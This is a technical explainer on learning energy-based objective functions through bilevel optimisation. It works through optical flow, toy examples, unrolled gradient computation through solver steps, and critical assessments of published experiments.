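# Learning an objective function from desired solutions by bilevel optimisation

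## What does it mean to learn an objective function from desired solutions?

An objective function assigns a number to every candidate solution of a problem, and an optimisation algorithm searches for the candidate with the lowest number. Route planning and image restoration both work this way. People usually write the objective function by hand, but a computer can also learn it from problems paired with their desired solutions. A neural network that outputs a single number then replaces the hand-written formula. An inner loop searches for the candidate that minimises the network's output, and an outer loop adjusts the network's weights until the inner loop ends at or near the desired solutions. This is a bilevel optimisation problem because one optimisation problem is nested inside another. Much of the literature calls the learned objective an energy, a term borrowed from physics, although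 it does not measure a physical quantity.

### An objective written by hand

Optical flow is the apparent motion of pixels between two consecutive images, I_1 and I_2. The task is to find, for each pixel p, a displacement w(p) with a horizontal part u(p) and a vertical part v(p). The natural starting point is to assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. For small motions this gives one equation per pixel,

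b_1 u + b_2 v = −b_t,

where b_1, b_2 and b_t are the rates at which brightness changes horizontally, vertically and over time. One equation cannot settle two unknowns. As Horn and Schunck (1981) explained, it fixes only the part of the motion that runs in the direction of the brightness gradient. Motion at right angles to that, along a line of equal brightness, stays free: someone who watches a long straight edge through a small hole cannot tell whether the edge is sliding along itself. Their remedy, in *Determining Optical Flow*, was a second assumption, that the apparent velocity varies smoothly almost everywhere in the image.

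The two assumptions together give the Horn-Schunck energy, written here as a sum over pixels:

E(u,v) = Σ_p [ (I_1(p) − I_2(p + w(p)))² + λ (‖∇u(p)‖² + ‖∇v(p)‖²) ]

The first part, the data term, grows when a pixel moves to a spot of different brightness. The second, the smoothness term, grows when neighbouring pixels move differently. The weight λ sets how much the smoothness term counts relative to the data term. At λ = 0 each pixel can move to any equally bright place in the other image, and at a very large λ the whole image moves as one block. Someone has to choose a value in between, because the two images don't determine it.

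λ is only the most visible guess. The data term goes wrong when a shadow passes over a surface that has not moved. The square in the smoothness term has a less obvious effect. Suppose a car drives past a wall, so that the true flow jumps by 10 pixels at the car's outline. Taken in one jump, that costs 10² = 100 times λ; spread over ten steps of one pixel each, it costs only 10 times λ. The smoothness term therefore favours a blurred outline, although the car has a sharp one.

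Researchers have modified this energy many times. Jeon, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Neuro-Optimization*, complain that many of the changes are heuristic and that comparing two of them takes a fair number of evaluations. They also note that hand-made objectives seldom match the measure used to judge the result. For optical flow, that measure is often the average end-point error, the mean distance between estimated and true displacements. The Horn-Schunck energy does not include the true displacements, so minimising it does not necessarily minimise the error.

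In *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems*, Habring, Holler and colleagues (2025) write the usual objective for tasks such as computed tomography, magnetic resonance imaging and deblurring as a data-fit term plus λ times a regulariser, which in practice encodes what a plausible image looks like. The measuring process and its noise usually determine the data-fit term, but people must either invent the regulariser or learn it from data. The case for learning in these problems is therefore much stronger for the regulariser than for the data-fit term.

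### The bilevel problem

Now suppose that nobody knows the right formula, but that someone can supply M solved problems, (a_1,t_1) to (a_M,t_M). Each a is a problem instance and each t its desired solution. For optical flow, a is a pair of images and t the true flow between them. Jeon and colleagues also give the example of human pose, where a is a flat, two-dimensional pose and t the matching pose in three dimensions. The task is to find weights θ such that minimising E_θ(x,a) over the candidate solution x gives t:

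min_θ (1/M) Σ_i L(x*(θ,a_i), t_i), where x*(θ,a_i) ∈ argmin_x E_θ(x,a_i)

The right-hand part is the inner problem, where x* is a candidate that minimises the objective with θ and a_i held fixed. The left-hand part is the outer problem. Its outer loss L measures how far x* is from the desired solution, for instance by the squared distance ‖x* − t‖². For optical flow, L can be the end-point error, so training directly targets the score people care about.

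*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes the energy E, which is minimised during inference, from the loss L, which is minimised during learning. The desired solution t appears only in L, so it isn't needed to solve a new problem after training. The inner loop finds the answer by minimising E with the weights fixed.

As a toy example, let x be a single number, let E_θ(x,a) = (x − θa)², and let the only training pair be a = 2, t = 6. At θ = 1 the objective has its minimum at x = 2, and the outer loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. Raising θ shifts the minimum to the right until, at θ = 3, it reaches x = 6 and the outer loss is zero.

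That inner problem is simple enough to solve on paper. When the objective is a neural network, a computer has to search for the solution, using a few standard tools. A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Here the last layer produces one number, and θ stands for all the weights together. A large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so it can stand in for an unknown formula, but this does not determine how much data it takes to find the right weights.

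The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way:

x_{n+1} = x_n − γ ∇_x E_θ(x_n, a)

The inner loop starts from a first guess x_0 and takes N steps of size γ. In the toy case with θ = 1, x_0 = 0 and γ = 0.25, the candidate moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. Backpropagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the network's output back to its input. Ordinary training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but the inner loop holds the weights fixed and updates the input x, so it uses gradients with respect to x.

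A local minimum is a point where a function is lower than at all nearby points, though it may not be the lowest overall. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so descent with suitable steps cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. A neural network is in general not convex in its input, so its energy landscape can have many local minima. Dai and Du (2026) warn in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the starting guess can then change the prediction significantly. The solver's output x_N may thus differ from the exact minimiser x*, both because the solver took only N steps and because it may have descended towards the wrong local minimum. Many methods still use x_N in place of x* in the outer loss.

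### A network that outputs the answer directly

The obvious alternative to a learned objective is a network f_θ that takes a and returns the answer in a single pass, as in most supervised learning. In optical flow, Jeon and colleagues credit such direct networks, beginning with FlowNet, with greatly improving accuracy with relatively little computation, although designing their structure takes much experience. A learned objective requires a whole search for each prediction, so it needs some advantage over a direct network to justify the extra computation.

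Formally, the direct network is a special case. Dai and Du point to the quadratic energy

E_θ(x,a) = ‖x − f_θ(a)‖² / (2σ²),

in which σ is any positive constant. Its only minimum lies at x = f_θ(a), and one run of the network finds it. An energy that has some other shape can express more than this. Take the problem "find a number whose square is a". The energy (x² − a)² needs two multiplications and a subtraction, and for a = 9 it has minima at both 3 and −3. A direct network has to compute the square root itself, and if its training data contain both answers in equal number, squared error will pull it towards their average, 0, which is wrong. Checking an answer can be much simpler than producing one, and most of the hope placed in learned objectives comes down to that asymmetry.

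This contrast is limited, however, because with a fixed start x_0 and a fixed N, the inner loop also gives one answer for each a. Jeon and colleagues remark that their inner loop amounts to a recurrent network, which repeats the same step. Trained on both square roots from a single fixed start, it would also tend towards their average. The inner loop differs from other recurrent networks in that every step must go down the slope of one scalar function, and whether this restriction helps is an empirical question.

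### The claimed gains

Supporters of learned objectives hope the extra computation will bring several advantages. These are still claims, and none follows from the bilevel formula alone.

The oldest concerns constraints among the parts of an answer. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a microscope image in which each pixel needs a label such as nucleus, nuclear membrane or cytoplasm. A labelling makes sense only if the membranes encircle the nuclei, and a system that labels each pixel on its own has no means of ensuring that. An objective scores the labelling as a whole. Older models of this kind, conditional random fields, fix in advance which labels interact, often only neighbouring ones. The structured prediction energy network, or SPEN, drops that limit. For a picture that may carry several labels at once, its energy has roughly the form

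E_θ(x,a) = −Σ_i x_i s_i(a) − h_θ(x),

where x_i lies between 0 and 1 and states how far label i applies, s_i(a) is the support for that label in the picture, and h_θ is a small network that looks at all the labels together. It can pick up that "beach" and "sea" tend to occur together without anyone writing that down. In *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015), Belanger and McCallum hypothesised that such models would reach higher accuracy from limited data, because they are more parsimonious and leave more room for expert knowledge. They offered this as a hypothesis. A deep direct network can also pick up dependencies among labels in its shared layers, so the comparison has to come from experiments.

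Another hope is that users can add terms after training. Dai and Du describe a robot planner that adds an energy for plausible movements to an energy for the destination and one for each obstacle, and needs no retraining when an obstacle appears. For a task with five conditions that each have ten possible values, separate energies would have to cover 50 cases, while a single model of all combinations would have to cover 100,000. But LeCun and colleagues noted in 2006 that energies have arbitrary units, so two energies trained separately may not be on comparable scales. As Dai and Du point out, whoever uses the sum therefore has to choose its weights. This brings back the λ that learning was supposed to remove. The summed landscape can also be harder to search than its parts.

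A third claim is that a solver can use more computation on harder problems. The usual direct network does the same amount of work on every input of a given size, whereas a solver can keep taking steps. Whether the extra steps help depends on how the solver behaves after the N steps used in training. Dai and Du state that training with a finite number of steps does not by itself guarantee that a longer search will give better predictions.

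Finally, the objective scores every answer, including answers from elsewhere, so it could be used to rank candidates or reject bad ones. But training does not require the scores to be reliable for these uses. LeCun and colleagues observe that prediction requires only that the right answer have the lowest energy. Ranking the wrong answers correctly is more demanding, and the outer loss in the bilevel formula depends only on where the search ends. One could also add to E_θ(x,a) any quantity that depends only on the problem a without changing the search path, so an energy of 3 on one problem and 5 on another need not mean that the first answer is better.

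### A short history

In 2006, LeCun and colleagues presented energy-based learning as a general framework in which a model is chosen from a family of energy functions and trained to give correct answers lower energy than incorrect ones. This framework does not require a loss on the answer found by minimising the energy. Samuel and Tappen (2009), in *Learning Optimized Map Estimates In Continuously-Valued Mrf Models*, fitted an existing image model through the quality of its energy minimiser. They reported that it compared favourably with the same kind of model under contrastive training, both in removing noise and in filling gaps. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, replaced the exact minimiser with the result of a fixed number of solver steps, which greatly reduced the computation needed for training. Belanger and McCallum's networks, first posted in 2015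 and published in 2016, introduced deep energies but used a margin loss, which requires a gap in energy between right and wrong answers. They left backpropagation through the solver to future work, and *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2017) added it. In 2019, Jeon and colleagues presented the two loops as a general way to learn objective functions, compared this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and tested it on toy problems and optical flow. Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization (IREM) applied the same idea to reasoning problems in 2022, training an energy by the squared error of the answer that the descent reaches. By November 2026, Dai and Du were also treating much of the computation that large models use while answering, such as choosing among sampled responses or refining a draft, as a search for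 low energy.

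## How do the inner solve and the outer weight update work?

Jeon and colleagues write the whole training procedure in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. In words:

1. Split the training pairs (a,t) into batches of h pairs.
2. For the first pair in a batch, set x to a starting guess x_0.
3. Take N gradient descent steps of size γ on x while θ stays fixed.
4. Keep x_N together with t, and do the same for the other pairs in the batch.
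5. Average the outer loss L(x_N,t) over the batch and change θ so as to lower that average.
6. Go on to the next batch. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training takes many epochs.

Step 3 is the inner loop. The outer loss depends only on the loop's end point, x_N, but θ affects the slope of E at every step, so x_N is a function of θ. An ordinary neural network optimiser can therefore use the derivative of x_N with respect to θ. This derivative involves second derivatives of E because the steps contain first derivatives.

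After training, only the inner loop runs: it starts from x_0, takes N steps and returns x_N.

### One update by hand

Take the toy objective again, now with factors of ½ to keep the derivatives tidy: E_θ(x,a) = ½(x − θa)² and L = ½(x_N − t)². The training pair is a = 2, t = 6. Let θ = 1, x_0 = 0, γ = 0.5 and N = 2. The gradient of E with respect to x is x − θa, which here equals x − 2, so the inner loop gives

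x_1 = 0 − 0.5 · (0 − 2) = 1

x_2 = 1 − 0.5 · (1 − 2) = 1.5

and the outer loss is L = ½(1.5 − 6)² = 10.125.

The outer loop now needs to know how x_2 would have changed with a different θ. Doing the same two steps with θ left as a letter gives x_1 = θ and x_2 = 1.5θ, so x_2 rises by 1.5 for each unit of θ. By the chain rule,

dL/dθ = (x_2 − t) · 1.5 = −4.5 · 1.5 = −6.75.

The gradient is negative, so θ should increase. A step size of 0.1 takes it to 1 + 0.1 · 6.75 = 1.675. Starting again from x_0 = 0, the inner loop ends at x_2 = 1.5 · 1.675 = 2.5125, and the outer loss drops to about 6.08.

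The update raised the energy of the answer, E at x_2, from ½(1.5 − 2)² = 0.125 to ½(2.5125 − 3.35)², or about 0.35, because the minimum moved further than the answer did. The outer loop changes E so that the search ends closer to t, even if the energy there rises. Further updates settle at θ = 4, where two steps reach exactly 6 although the minimum of E is at 8.

With more pairs in the batch, the outer loop averages their gradients. For a second pair with a = 1 and t = 3, the inner solve gives x_2 = 0.75θ, and the gradient at θ = 1 is (0.75 − 3) · 0.75 = −1.6875. The average over both pairs is about −4.22, so the same step size takes θ to 1.42 instead of 1.675.

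### The start, the step size and the number of steps

For the toy objective, the result of the inner loop has a closed form:

x_N = (1−γ)^N x_0 + (1 − (1−γ)^N) θa

The inner solve returns a weighted average of the starting guess and the true minimum. At γ = 0.5, the starting guess has a quarter of the weight after two steps and less than a thousandth after ten. If there are several local minima, the influence of the starting guess may not fade at all.

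There are several ways to choose x_0. Domke mentioned fitting it along with the weights. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* first trains a direct network on its own, then starts the inner loop from that network's output. Others start from random noise, including *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same two loops for language. There, x is a probability distribution over the next piece of text, and the inner loop turns a random distribution into a prediction. A good starting point makes training easier because the objective needs the right shape only in a small region. It also makes it harder to tell how much of the final accuracy comes from the objective.

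Restricting the objective can remove the dependence on x_0. Jeon, Lee and Choi (2020), in *Differentiable Forward and Backward Fixed-Point Iteration Layers*, assume that one solver step always brings any two candidates closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such a step leads to the same point from every start, so they set x_0 to any value, such as zeros, and run the solver until it converges. They found that small initial weights were enough in practice to keep this property during training. However, the restricted objective can have only one point where its gradient is zero, so it could not represent the two square roots of 9 as separate minima.

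The step size γ affects whether the search converges. In the toy problem, γ = 1 reaches the minimum in one step, γ = 2 makes x alternate between 0 and 4 when θ = 1, and any larger γ makes x diverge. But a learned objective has no fixed scale. Multiplying E by ten has the same effect on the search as multiplying γ by ten, so training can adjust the effective step size, and a value of γ means little without knowing the scale of E. Domke relied on this and set γ = 1 for gradient descent. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* instead trains a separate step size for each step. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), in which small networks solve puzzles by descending a learned energy over a hidden state, uses γ between 200 and 250.

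Training with a single γ and a single N also lets the weights fit one particular path, so Gladstone and colleagues and Chen and colleagues draw both at random during training. The benefit varies widely. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, fixing the step size lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model only from 98.96% to 97.59%. In a language test by Gladstone and colleagues, extra computation at test time improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 18.7% with the full training recipe but by only 0.19% without the random step size.

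Increasing the number of steps, N, brings x_N closer to a minimum, but it takes more time, and plain backpropagation has to store every step. Domke warns that if the search instead stops when it has converged, the result may no longer be differentiable in the weights, because a tiny change in θ can change the number of steps and make the result jump. The 2017 paper reports that it was important to keep the same N in training and testing. When its networks removed noise from depth images, 3 steps gave better results than 20, possibly because a short chain of steps is easier to train.

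It also changes the outer loss so that the search gets close early. Instead of judging x_N alone, it averages the losses of all the steps,

L = (1/N) Σ_n w_n ℓ(x_n,t), with w_n = 1/(N − n + 1),

where ℓ is the loss of a single point, so later points count for more. In the worked example x_1 = 1 has a loss of 12.5 and a weight of ½, x_2 has a loss of 10.125 and a weight of 1, and the total is ½(6.25 + 10.125) ≈ 8.19. Chen and colleagues do something similar with the last seven steps.

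All of this requires an x that can change by small amounts, but a label such as "nucleus" is discrete. The usual solution is to let x hold a probability for each label and round at the end. However, gradient steps can push probabilities below 0 or above 1, and clipping them back makes their derivative zero, so the outer loop would get no gradient through those entries. Belanger et al. (2017) therefore ran the descent on unrestricted scores and converted them into probabilities before each evaluation of the energy.

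### Four toy tasks

Jeon and colleagues first tried their version on four problems with known answers. The training procedure had only the pairs (a,t), not the formulas.

| Task | Desired solution t | An objective with its minimum there |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | a + d, for one fixed random vector d | ‖x − (a + d)‖² |
| Linear equations | W⁻¹a, for one fixed invertible matrix W | ‖Wx − a‖² |
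| Box constraint | a, with every entry clipped to the range −1 to 1 | ‖x − a‖² inside the box, infinite outside |
| Simplex | the probability distribution closest to a | ‖x − a‖² on the set of distributions, infinite elsewhere |

In each task, x, a and t each have 10 entries. The network passes the 20 numbers in x and a through a layer of 64 units with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second layer turns the results into 64 new numbers, and the output is the mean of their squares. Every epoch used 10,000 new random problems in batches of 100, and the test set had 1,000 problems. The outer loss was the mean squared error, and N was 1,000.

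The step size γ was most likely 10⁻³. A text version of the paper has 10³, but it also lacks the minus sign in the lower bound of the box constraint. A step size of 1,000 is possible but would be an odd choice, because the search would be stable only where the curvature of the learned objective stays below 0.002.

Jeon and colleagues present their results only as curves, without final errors. Training and test losses fall over the epochs, and the test loss also falls over the steps of the inner loop. To show the learned objective around a target, they moved x away from the target in ten random directions and plotted the objective's mean and spread at each distance. The resulting shape is well suited to descent. These results are decent evidence that the two loops can be trained together over 1,000 steps. However, the plot covers only the area around the target for one sample input, so it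 cannot rule out other minima further away.

The tasks also suit the network very well. Its output is a mean of squares, and so are the ideal objectives for the first two tasks, up to a constant factor. The box constraint looks harder, because the formula in the table jumps to infinity. But the network does not need that formula. Clipping takes two ReLU units per entry,

clip(a_i) = ReLU(a_i + 1) − ReLU(a_i − 1) − 1,

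and x_i takes another two, as ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(−x_i). That makes 40 units for ten entries, and the network has 64. It can thus compute the answer directly and put a square around the difference from x. For at least three of the four tasks, then, success does not require an objective that is simpler than the map from a to t. A direct network trained on the same pairs would have shown whether the search adds anything, and the experiment has none.

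The entries of a also had a smaller standard deviation in the test problems (1) than in the training problems (2), so clipping affected only about 32% of them in testing, compared with about 62% in training.

### Optical flow

For their one real application, Jeon and colleagues kept most of the Horn-Schunck energy but replaced the two images with feature images J_1 = g_θ(I_1) and J_2 = g_θ(I_2). Here g_θ is a U-Net, a network that turns an image into a stack of new images of the same size. The data term at pixel p becomes (J_1(p) − J_2(p + w(p)))², so training g_θ changes which features the term compares. If a shadow passes over a wall, g_θ can in principle produce features that stay the same even though the brightness changes. The smoothness term is unchanged, including the square that favours blurred outlines. Jeon and colleagues fixed λ at 180, a value they had obtained by training λ along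 with the weights in earlier runs.

The inner loop started from the output of PWC-Net rather than from zero flow. PWC-Net is a network that predicts flow directly, and it was then among the best for this task. A poor start would have required shaping the objective over too wide a range of flows. The step size was 1.0, and N was 10, the most that fitted in the graphics card's memory. The outer loss was the average end-point error.

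Jeon and colleagues trained on 908 items from Sintel, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known, and tested on the other 133. PWC-Net's flow had an average error of 2.534 pixels on the test items, and ten steps of descent reduced it by 1.3%, to 2.502.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the improvement is not an accident, since the error falls smoothly from step to step. Training applied the outer loss only to the tenth step, so the fall over the first nine suggests that the descent moves in a useful direction throughout. But it does not show how much of the gain is due to learning. The original Horn-Schunck energy, started from the same flow, might also have improved it a little, and they do not report that test. They also do not compare against a network of similar size that corrects PWC-Net's output in one pass, or against PWC-Net trained further on the same 908 items. The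 gain is 1.3% from a single reported run, and it could easily disappear in any of these comparisons.

Their 2020 paper has better comparisons, though not for this energy. A network that repeats one free-form update until the result settles removed noise from images better than a single pass through a network of the same structure, by 0.25 decibels at the lowest noise level and 0.65 at the highest. Adding a small layer of this kind to FlowNet, an optical flow network, visibly lowered the error and increased the number of parameters by less than 0.01%. Neither network computes an objective, so these results support only the use of iteration.

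### Is it a valid objective?

Domke and the 2017 paper had both used the two loops before 2019. The 2017 paper also credits Brakel and colleagues (2013) with applying Domke's method to deep energy models. Jeon and colleagues cite neither Domke nor the 2017 paper. They compare their method with networks that imitate the steps of a solver, and claim that their method has the advantage of learning a valid objective, while such networks correspond to no particular one.

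Those networks go back to Gregor and LeCun in 2010. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) describes how each iteration of a known algorithm becomes one layer, so that a pass through the network amounts to running the algorithm for a fixed number of iterations. Training then adjusts parts of the layers, and whether the network still has an objective depends on which parts. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) distinguishes networks that learn only the regulariser from those that learn some or all components of the update. In the first kind, each step can still be a gradient step on the sum of a data-fit term and the learned regulariser, and that sum is then the objective. The claim by Jeon and colleagues is therefore right about many unrolled networks, but not all.

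There is an exact criterion. Write a solver step as x_{n+1} = x_n − γU(x_n), where U is some smooth update rule. If U is the gradient of a scalar function, its matrix of derivatives is symmetric: entry i of U changes with x_j at the same rate as entry j changes with x_i. The converse also holds when x can be any vector, and *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) uses this condition for update rules in general. A free-form network has no reason to satisfy it. Take

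U(x) = (x_1 − x_2, x_1 + x_2),

where x_1 and x_2 are for once the two entries of x. The first entry of U falls as x_2 rises, and the second rises with x_1, so the matrix is not symmetric. With γ = 0.5 the search goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and then to (0, −0.5), spiralling in towards (0, 0). It converges to a definite answer, yet no function has U as its gradient. Finding the right answer is therefore no proof that there is an objective behind the steps.

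By this criterion Jeon and colleagues are correct, since their network outputs one number and every step follows its gradient. But this holds for any differentiable network with a scalar output, trained or not. A valid objective should also have its minimum at the desired solution, which neither the architecture nor the outer loss ensures. In the worked example, the steps end at the right answer, 6, but the minimum is at 8. In a regression test that *NOVAS* (2020) reproduces, an energy trained through ten gradient steps gave a very low loss but did not reflect the true relationship between input and output. The 2017 paper concedes that with very small N one can no longer say that the network minimises its energy, but accepts this if the predictions are accurate. The toy tasks, with 1,000 steps and a bowl around the target, give the claim some support in the stronger sense, while the optical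 flow test, with ten steps from a good start, gives it hardly any.

Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether following a gradient produces better answers. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues trained two similar small networks, one as an objective and one as a free-form update, to assign texts labels from a set of 159. The objective reached an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, of 43.2, and the free-form update reached 43.4, compared with 39.6 for a direct network from earlier work. The repeated updates seem to have helped, but using an objective made no difference.

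When Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a directly learned update and left the rest of the training unchanged, accuracy on the Sudoku puzzles fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. They used one random seed and kept the noise, normalisation and stopping rule chosen for the energy model. Other models with directly learned updates, run in their own set-ups and with roughly three to four times as many parameters, reach up to 97.9%, against 99.4% for the best version of the energy model. The energy model's advantage on these puzzles is probably real, but much closer to this 1.5-point gap than to the 39-point drop.

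## How is the gradient found by differentiating every solver step?

In the worked example, the outer gradient of −6.75 came from writing out both solver steps with θ left as a symbol. This is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Instead, a computer can run the solver once, store the points x_0 to x_N, and apply the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first. This method, called unrolling, treats the N steps as N layers of one deep network that share the weights θ.

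### The backward sweep

The weights affect x_N through every step, so the outer gradient is a sum of N contributions. To find them, the backward sweep carries a vector g_n, the derivative of the outer loss L with respect to x_n. This vector describes how L would change if x_n changed slightly and the remaining steps ran as usual.

At the end point, g_N is simply the gradient of L at x_N. For earlier points, recall the solver step x_{n+1} = x_n − γ∇_x E_θ(x_n,a). A nudge to x_n has two effects: it moves the point from which the step starts, and it changes the slope there. Together they give

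g_n = (I − γH_n) g_{n+1},

where I is the identity matrix and H_n is the Hessian of E at x_n. A change in θ affects the step from x_n to x_{n+1} only through the slope. That step therefore contributes

c_n = −γ M_n g_{n+1},

where M_n holds the mixed derivatives ∂²E/∂θ∂x, which describe how the slope in x changes with each weight. The outer gradient is the sum c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1}. Domke proved this in 2012 for a procedure he called back-gd. He also derived backward sweeps for heavy-ball, which is gradient descent with momentum, and for L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent gradients.

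In the worked example, the Hessian is 1, the mixed derivative is −a = −2, and γ is 0.5. The factor I − γH is therefore 0.5 and −γM is 1. The sweep runs as follows:

1. At the end point, g_2 = 1.5 − 6 = −4.5, so the second step contributes −4.5.
2. One step back, g_1 = 0.5 · (−4.5) = −2.25, so the first step contributes −2.25.

The sum is −6.75, as before. The first step counts for half as much because the second step halves any change in x_1.

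The sweep also gives two other derivatives with almost no extra computation. One more multiplication gives g_0 = −1.125, the derivative with respect to the starting guess. The derivative with respect to the size of a single step is −∇_x E(x_n) · g_{n+1}, which is −4.5 for both steps here. Training can therefore adjust the starting guess and the step sizes together with the weights.

### The curvature term

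Jeon and colleagues write that their method needs only the mixed second derivative, not the second derivative in x. This is true for a single step from a fixed start. With more steps, leaving out the Hessian replaces the factor I − γH_n with I. In the worked example, both steps would then contribute −4.5, and the total would be −9 instead of −6.75.

With several variables, leaving out the Hessian changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. The change in direction does more harm, because θ would still move the right way if only the size were wrong. Suppose the solver takes 1,000 steps, and γ times the curvature is 0.1 in one direction of x and 0.001 in another. Adding up the factors over all the steps gives a weight of about 10 for the steep direction and 632 for the shallow one. Without the Hessian, both get a weight of 1,000, which is about 100 times the correct weight for the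 steep direction but less than twice the correct weight for the shallow one.

The mistake probably affects only their explanation. Jeon and colleagues report that the method ran without problems in TensorFlow and PyTorch. Automatic differentiation in such libraries tracks how each x_n depends on all earlier steps unless the programmer prevents it, so it includes the curvature term even if the programmer has overlooked it. They are right that the method never needs a complete Hessian.

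### Products instead of matrices

For an image of 321 by 481 pixels, x has 154,401 entries and its Hessian has about 24 billion. The backward sweep only uses the Hessian multiplied by the vector g_{n+1}, and that product again has 154,401 entries. It describes how the gradient of E changes as x moves in the direction of g_{n+1}, so one can approximate it by comparing two gradients:

H_n v ≈ [∇_x E(x_n + rv) − ∇_x E(x_n − rv)] / (2r),

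where v is g_{n+1} and r is a small number. The same two points also give M_n v if one takes the gradients with respect to θ instead. Domke used this method, so his users had to supply only first derivatives. He found the products accurate to several digits, even when each one fed into the next.

Automatic differentiation computes these products without the approximation, but the order of its operations affects how much memory it needs. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) compares the available orders. The standard one, backpropagation over backpropagation, records the whole gradient calculation and then goes back through that record. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the program can instead carry the derivative along v forward while it computes the gradient, so it doesn't need to store the intermediate values of the inner backward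 pass.

Kemaev and colleagues tested three tasks in which the inner loop trains a language model, so their x is that model's weights. The new order cut the memory for intermediate values by about 75% in 80% of the configurations, and by more than 90% in the best cases. The median saving in time was 12%. The mathematics is the same for a learned objective, but x is usually much smaller there, and the new order saves less when the network is small.

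### Time and memory

The time for the sweep grows in proportion to the number of steps. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) gives it as a constant multiple of the solver's running time.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, give a factor of 3 to 4 for the time each step of the sweep takes. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* saves some of this time when the search converges before step N, by starting the sweep at the point of convergence, because the later steps change nothing.

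Memory is the tighter limit. Plain backpropagation stores x_n for every step, along with the network's internal values from computing the next gradient. If each step's internal values take up 100 times as much space as x, ten steps need 1,010 units of memory, where one unit is the size of x. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only the points x_n and recomputing the internal values for one step at a time during the sweep. The ten steps then need about 110 units, but the network must be run again for each step.

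This matters for the optical flow test by Jeon and colleagues, where memory limited N to 10. Their pseudocode runs the U-Net on both images in every inner step, although the features it produces do not depend on the flow. If their program did the same and kept each result, it stored ten copies of the same features. Computing them once, before the loop, would probably have left enough memory for many more steps.

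For very long searches, even the points x_n take up too much memory. The solver can then store only some of them and recover the others by rerunning from the nearest stored point. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) does this repeatedly on shorter and shorter segments to differentiate through the entire training of a model. Its method, REPLAY, stores on the order of k·log_k(N) states and runs the solver 1 + log_k(N) times, where the user chooses k. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, that means roughly 30 stored states and four runs.

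The program can instead update the derivative of x_n with respect to θ as the solver runs, without a backward sweep. In the worked example, this derivative goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5. The program doesn't need to store earlier points, but it has to keep one column of numbers for each weight. This works well for tuning λ alone but is impractical for a network with a million weights.

### Keeping the gradient alive

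In a search of 20 steps, the first step's contribution passes through 19 factors of the form I − γH. If γ times the curvature is 0.5, each factor is 0.5, and the contribution shrinks to about two millionths of its original size. If γ times the curvature is 3, each factor is −2, and the contribution grows about 500,000-fold. The shrinkage can be accurate, as in the worked example, where an early step has little influence on where the search ends. But it leaves training with hardly any information about how to improve the early part of the search.

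Belanger, Yang and McCallum ran into this and several related problems, and *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* gives a remedy for each. Averaging the loss over all steps, as described above, helps because every point x_n then adds its own error to the sweep. In the worked example, the first step contributes −2.375 of the averaged loss's gradient of −4.625, so its share rises from a third to just over half.

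For labels, the remedy was the descent on unrestricted scores described above. Belanger and colleagues also considered entropic mirror descent, which multiplies the probabilities by positive factors and rescales them to sum to 1. They thought this method was more prone to vanishing gradients than adding each update to the scores. As printed, however, the two formulas produce the same probabilities if both use the slope with respect to the probabilities, because taking logarithms turns the multiplications into those same additions. Any advantage would then have to come from rounding or implementation details.

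The objective must also have useful second derivatives in x. A network made only of linear layers and ReLU units consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. Its Hessian is zero on every piece, so it gives the sweep no curvature information. Belanger and colleagues instead used SoftPlus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. Only the parts of the network that process x need this change, so a part that extracts features from a can keep its ReLU units. The toy network of Jeon and colleagues avoids the problem partly by squaring its outputs, which gives each piece some curvature, although the curvature still jumps at the kinks.

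Two further measures make training steadier. Belanger and colleagues first trained the terms that score each label separately, then held them fixed for a few epochs while training the terms that connect the labels. For label problems, they also added an entropy term, which makes the energy more strongly curved and helps the descent converge.

### What truncation saved in Domke's experiments

Domke compared his truncated searches with implicit differentiation, which minimises the energy almost exactly and then solves a system of linear equations to get the gradient.

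The first test was small enough for implicit differentiation to finish. Domke turned eight photographs into black-and-white images, added noise, and trained a quadratic energy to recover the correct label for each pixel. With 15 steps, heavy-ball and L-BFGS reached about the same test error as implicit differentiation, with all three between 12.7% and 13.0%. Implicit differentiation needed fewer weight updates, but each update took so many evaluations of the energy gradient that it was much slower overall. It also needed a carefully chosen tolerance, because stopping the minimisation too early gave bad gradients.

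The second test was to label regions of outdoor scenes at a resolution of about 80 by 107 pixels. Each method was allowed ten million gradient evaluations, or several days on an eight-core computer. Implicit differentiation completed only a few weight updates in that time. Unrolled L-BFGS reduced the training loss the most. Domke presents these results as training curves and example images, so the test gives good evidence about speed but little about accuracy on new scenes.

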